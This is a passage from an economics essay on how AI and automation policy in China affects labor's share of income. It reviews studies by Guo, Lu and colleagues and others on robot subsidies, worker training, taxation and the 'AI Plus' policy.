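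Price data could help to decide between a product elasticity of 3 and one of 0.6, even without information about AI. If preferences are unchanged, services can gain share of spending only by becoming cheaper relative to manufactures when the elasticity is 3, and only by becoming more expensive when it is 0.6. The comparison would also have to allow for rising incomes, since richer households may spend a larger share on services whatever happens to prices.

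## What the paper advises on industrial policy and distribution

Guo's model has two main implications for policy, though these are inferences from the model rather than a list of Guo's own recommendations. Governments need to know how industries differ before promoting AI, because the same support can enlarge one industry and shrink another. They also can't assume that growth from AI will raise labor's share of income, so they may need separate measures to protect it.

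Guo has given more specific advice in later work. Pan Shan and Guo (2024), in *人工智能、岗位结构变迁与服务型制造*, study how production work in Chinese manufacturing is giving way to service work such as design and sales. In their model, AI speeds up this change if it favors production jobs and the two kinds of work are poor substitutes. Manufacturing then becomes more productive relative to other industries and keeps its share of real output. They recommend more AI research, closer integration of different jobs within an industry, and lower barriers to changing jobs. This advice is mostly about upgrading industry, and none of it guarantees workers a larger share of income.

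### Choosing where to promote AI

A government could try to raise labor's share by promoting AI in chosen industries. To do so, it would have to know the elasticities that determine which industries grow, and nobody has measured these for each Chinese industry.

In the worked example of manufacturing and services, doubling AI raises the national labor share by 0.17 percentage points if the product elasticity is 0.5 and lowers it by the same amount if the elasticity is 1.5. An official who gives the lower value a 60 percent chance can expect a gain of only about 0.03 points from doubling AI, while risking a loss of 0.17 points.

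Officials could support AI in a few cities and extend whatever works, but the results would be hard to judge without better measures of whether firms have actually adopted AI, which Li and Wang call for. A local trial would also miss part of the between-industry effect. If one city's factories cut their costs, they can take customers from factories elsewhere, which can't happen when every city adopts the same technology.

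A government that wants to steer AI toward one industry faces a separate difficulty, because building data centers can increase the supply of AI but doesn't control which industries use it. The government needs a narrower tool, such as an equipment subsidy or a tax cut. In Guo and Gong's simulated tax cuts, manufacturing's share of real output and its share at current prices moved in opposite directions, so a government that wants to support manufacturing would also have to decide which share to raise.

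AI policy seems to move workers between industries. Chen, Chen and Gong (2025), in *人工智能如何驱动劳动力再配置?*, use a survey of Chinese households from 2016 to 2022 to study the government's AI pilot zones. They find that the zones moved workers from services into manufacturing, especially younger workers and those with good digital skills. These moves also made labor allocation within services less efficient.

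If services pay a larger share of their income to labor than manufacturing does, a shift toward manufacturing tends to lower the national labor share. The evidence is only suggestive, because an industry's share of workers can change differently from its share of income. Still, it is a warning that a policy can clearly change industrial structure while worsening distribution.

### China's robot subsidies

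China's subsidies for industrial robots are a more direct test of what happens when a government makes automation cheaper. Under "Made in China 2025", local governments have subsidized purchases of robots and related equipment since 2015 and have had wide discretion over the rates. According to the Philadelphia Fed, China had 25 robots per 10,000 workers in 2013 and 187 in 2019, though the subsidies may explain only part of that growth.

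*The Future of Labor*, by Hong Cheng, Lukasz Drozd, Rahul Giri, Mathieu Taschereau-Dumouchel and Junjie Xia, examines these subsidies using data for 2015 to 2017 from a large survey of manufacturers. The survey recorded how much each automating firm spent on robots and how much subsidy it received. This helps separate the effect of cheaper robots from other reasons to automate, such as a surge in orders.

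They found that cheaper automation equipment greatly reduced labor's share in firms that automated, while changes in the cost of other capital had no substantial negative effect. A subsidy for robots may therefore reduce labor's share where cheaper finance for ordinary buildings and machines would not.

At their estimated elasticity of substitution of 3.8, a subsidy that cuts the price of automation by 10 percent raises spending on automation relative to wages by about 34 percent if wage rates stay the same. For a firm that spends 10 yuan on automation for every 90 yuan in wages, the wage share of the combined amount falls from 90 to about 87 percent. If such firms account for a tenth of all spending on automation and wages, the average fall across firms is only about 0.3 percentage points.

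The small number of automating firms therefore limits labor's losses. The five economists expect labor to lose much more income if robots keep getting cheaper, and they note that progress in AI may lead more firms to automate. Their estimate, however, measures labor's share of income within firms. A subsidized firm might win new customers and hire more people even as wages become a smaller part of its income.

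Other kinds of support for AI may have a different effect. Zeng and Zhao found that labor's share rose in the AI pilot zones, mainly to the benefit of ordinary employees. The zones offered companies more than cheaper machines, so this result doesn't refute the robot study. Together, the two findings suggest that the form of support matters, and that governments should be most careful with subsidies that only make it cheaper to replace people.

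Zeng and Zhao also find a larger rise in labor's share where the minimum wage is higher, but Lu and colleagues point out that higher minimum wages can lead firms to automate. Combining AI promotion with a higher minimum wage may therefore help workers who keep their jobs while making some of those jobs less secure.

### Labor's share and workers' income

Workers can be better off with a lower labor share. If AI raises national income from 100 to 120 while labor's share falls from 50 to 45 percent, workers' total income rises from 50 to 54. A government that blocked the technology to protect the share would leave workers poorer than they would have been, unless it found another way to get the same growth.

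The labor share still matters, partly because it affects household spending. The extra 4 might also go to a few highly paid specialists while many other workers lose income. But these concerns are reasons to look at wages, employment and household income as well, and an output loss needs a stronger justification than a higher labor share.

Lu and colleagues take a similar position. They reject reversing automation or the growth of services, which they see as normal parts of development. They prefer training workers, keeping employment stable, and using taxes, social insurance and transfers to reduce the remaining gaps.

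### Training workers and easing moves into services

Lu and colleagues recommend investing in the skills of manufacturing workers and encouraging some of them to move into services. They simulate each change from 2020 to 2050, holding other conditions fixed. The table compares these remedies with two other changes in their model: better skills among service workers and faster capital growth.

| Simulated change | Effect through shifts between industries | Effect within industries | Total change in labor's share | Pay in services relative to manufacturing |
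|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing workers' skills grow 2% a year | −1.8 points | +4.3 points | +2.5 points | Falls |
| Service workers, as a share of the 2020 workforce, grow 1% a year through moves from manufacturing | +4.9 points | −4.0 points | +0.9 points | Falls |
| Service workers' skills grow 2% a year | +5.0 points | +1.6 points | +6.6 points | Rises |
| Capital grows 5% a year | −11.2 points | −13.6 points | −24.8 points | Rises |

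Training service workers raises labor's share of income by more than twice as much as training manufacturing workers. Lu and colleagues favor training manufacturing workers because it also narrows the pay gap between the sectors, whereas training service workers would widen it. The choice depends on how much a government values equality among workers compared with raising labor's share.

The remedies also have small effects compared with capital growth. If the effects simply added up, thirty years of better skills in manufacturing would offset only about a tenth of the fall in labor's share of income from capital growing at 5 percent a year.

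These results depend on Lu and colleagues' product elasticity of 3. If it were below one, training manufacturing workers would move spending toward services, and that shift would add to labor's share instead of reducing it. Moving workers into services would push spending toward manufacturing, and the policy could lower labor's share. Lu and colleagues' advice therefore depends on some of the same information as Guo's model.

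*数字经济发展、产业结构转型与劳动收入份额提升* (2024) also supports training. Using a multi-sector model and data on 286 Chinese cities, it finds that the digital economy currently promotes structural change but lowers labor's share, and that a better-educated and more skilled workforce can make structural change compatible with a higher labor share. The paper covers digital technology in general, but it suggests that governments should invest in skills alongside technology instead of waiting for jobs to disappear.

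### Taxes and public spending

Song, Huang and colleagues want China to rely more on direct taxes, such as income tax, and less on indirect taxes, which sellers include in their prices. They also propose larger tax allowances for wages, better collection of taxes on income from property, and more government spending on education, housing, health care and social security.

In their data on listed companies, digital technology reduces labor's share less in regions that rely more on direct taxes. The baseline fall is 25.4 points per unit of their digital index, and it is about 3.8 points smaller where the direct-tax share is 10 percentage points higher. Public spending has a much weaker effect. Raising the ratio of spending on these social programs to spending on public services by one reduces the fall by only 0.9 points from a baseline of 27.1.

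More direct taxation looks like the best remedy for labor's share, but it has a drawback that their advice doesn't address. Digital technology also widens the pay gap between service and production jobs, and it does so more in regions with more direct taxation. A direct-tax share 10 points higher adds about 1.2 to the increase in the pay ratio, on top of a baseline of 6.7.

It's also unclear whether taxes cause either difference. Regions that collect more direct tax may simply be richer or have different kinds of companies. A study of companies before and after a tax reform would be more convincing.

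The labor income share is also a poor way to judge such measures because it leaves out taxes and benefits. If a government taxes profits and gives the money to low-paid workers, those workers are better off, but the labor income share may not change. Redistribution has an important advantage over steering AI, because officials can respond to the incomes they observe and don't have to predict elasticities.

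Song, Huang and colleagues propose subsidizing digital equipment for small companies, partly to stop labor's share falling too quickly. This seems likely to work against that aim, because they find that digital technology lowers labor's share more in small companies than in large ones, and the robot study found that cheaper automation lowers it too. Their proposals to favor equipment that works with people, and to use productivity gains for pay and training, look more promising. But a subsidy for such equipment would need enforceable conditions, since a company can call almost any machine "collaborative".

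### The "AI Plus" policy

China's current AI policy links promoting AI with distributing its benefits, at least as an aim. In its "AI Plus" opinions, quoted in Liu and Yuan (2026), *人工智能、技能剥离与企业收入差距*, the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for faster development of "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth led by advanced technology, and for all the people to share in the results of AI development.

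Sharing the results could mean higher wages for workers, lower prices for consumers or better public services from the state. Higher wages can raise the labor income share, but the other two can improve people's lives without doing so. The quoted aim is therefore broader than raising labor's share in primary distribution, the goal Lu and colleagues cite from the Communist Party's 2022 congress report. It doesn't specify a tax, a wage rule or a target for labor's share.

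Liu and Yuan suggest measures that could make the aim more concrete. They want the government to direct research subsidies and tax breaks toward AI that helps ordinary employees, and to judge AI research projects partly by whether they fill gaps in human skills. They also propose tracking job advertisements for early signs of changing skill needs, so that universities can adjust their courses.

Among 3,006 listed companies between 2017 and 2023, ten more mentions of AI in a company's annual report is associated with about 1.6 percent higher pay for ordinary employees and 0.4 percent higher pay for managers. This narrows the pay gap between the two groups within companies, but labor's share can still fall if profits grow faster than the total wage bill.

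Liu and Yuan find that AI lowers advertised pay for administrative and clerical jobs. They propose social insurance subsidies and temporary tax relief for these workers, along with programs to place them in new jobs. This help could begin when advertised pay starts to fall, even if AI's effect on the national labor share is still unknown.
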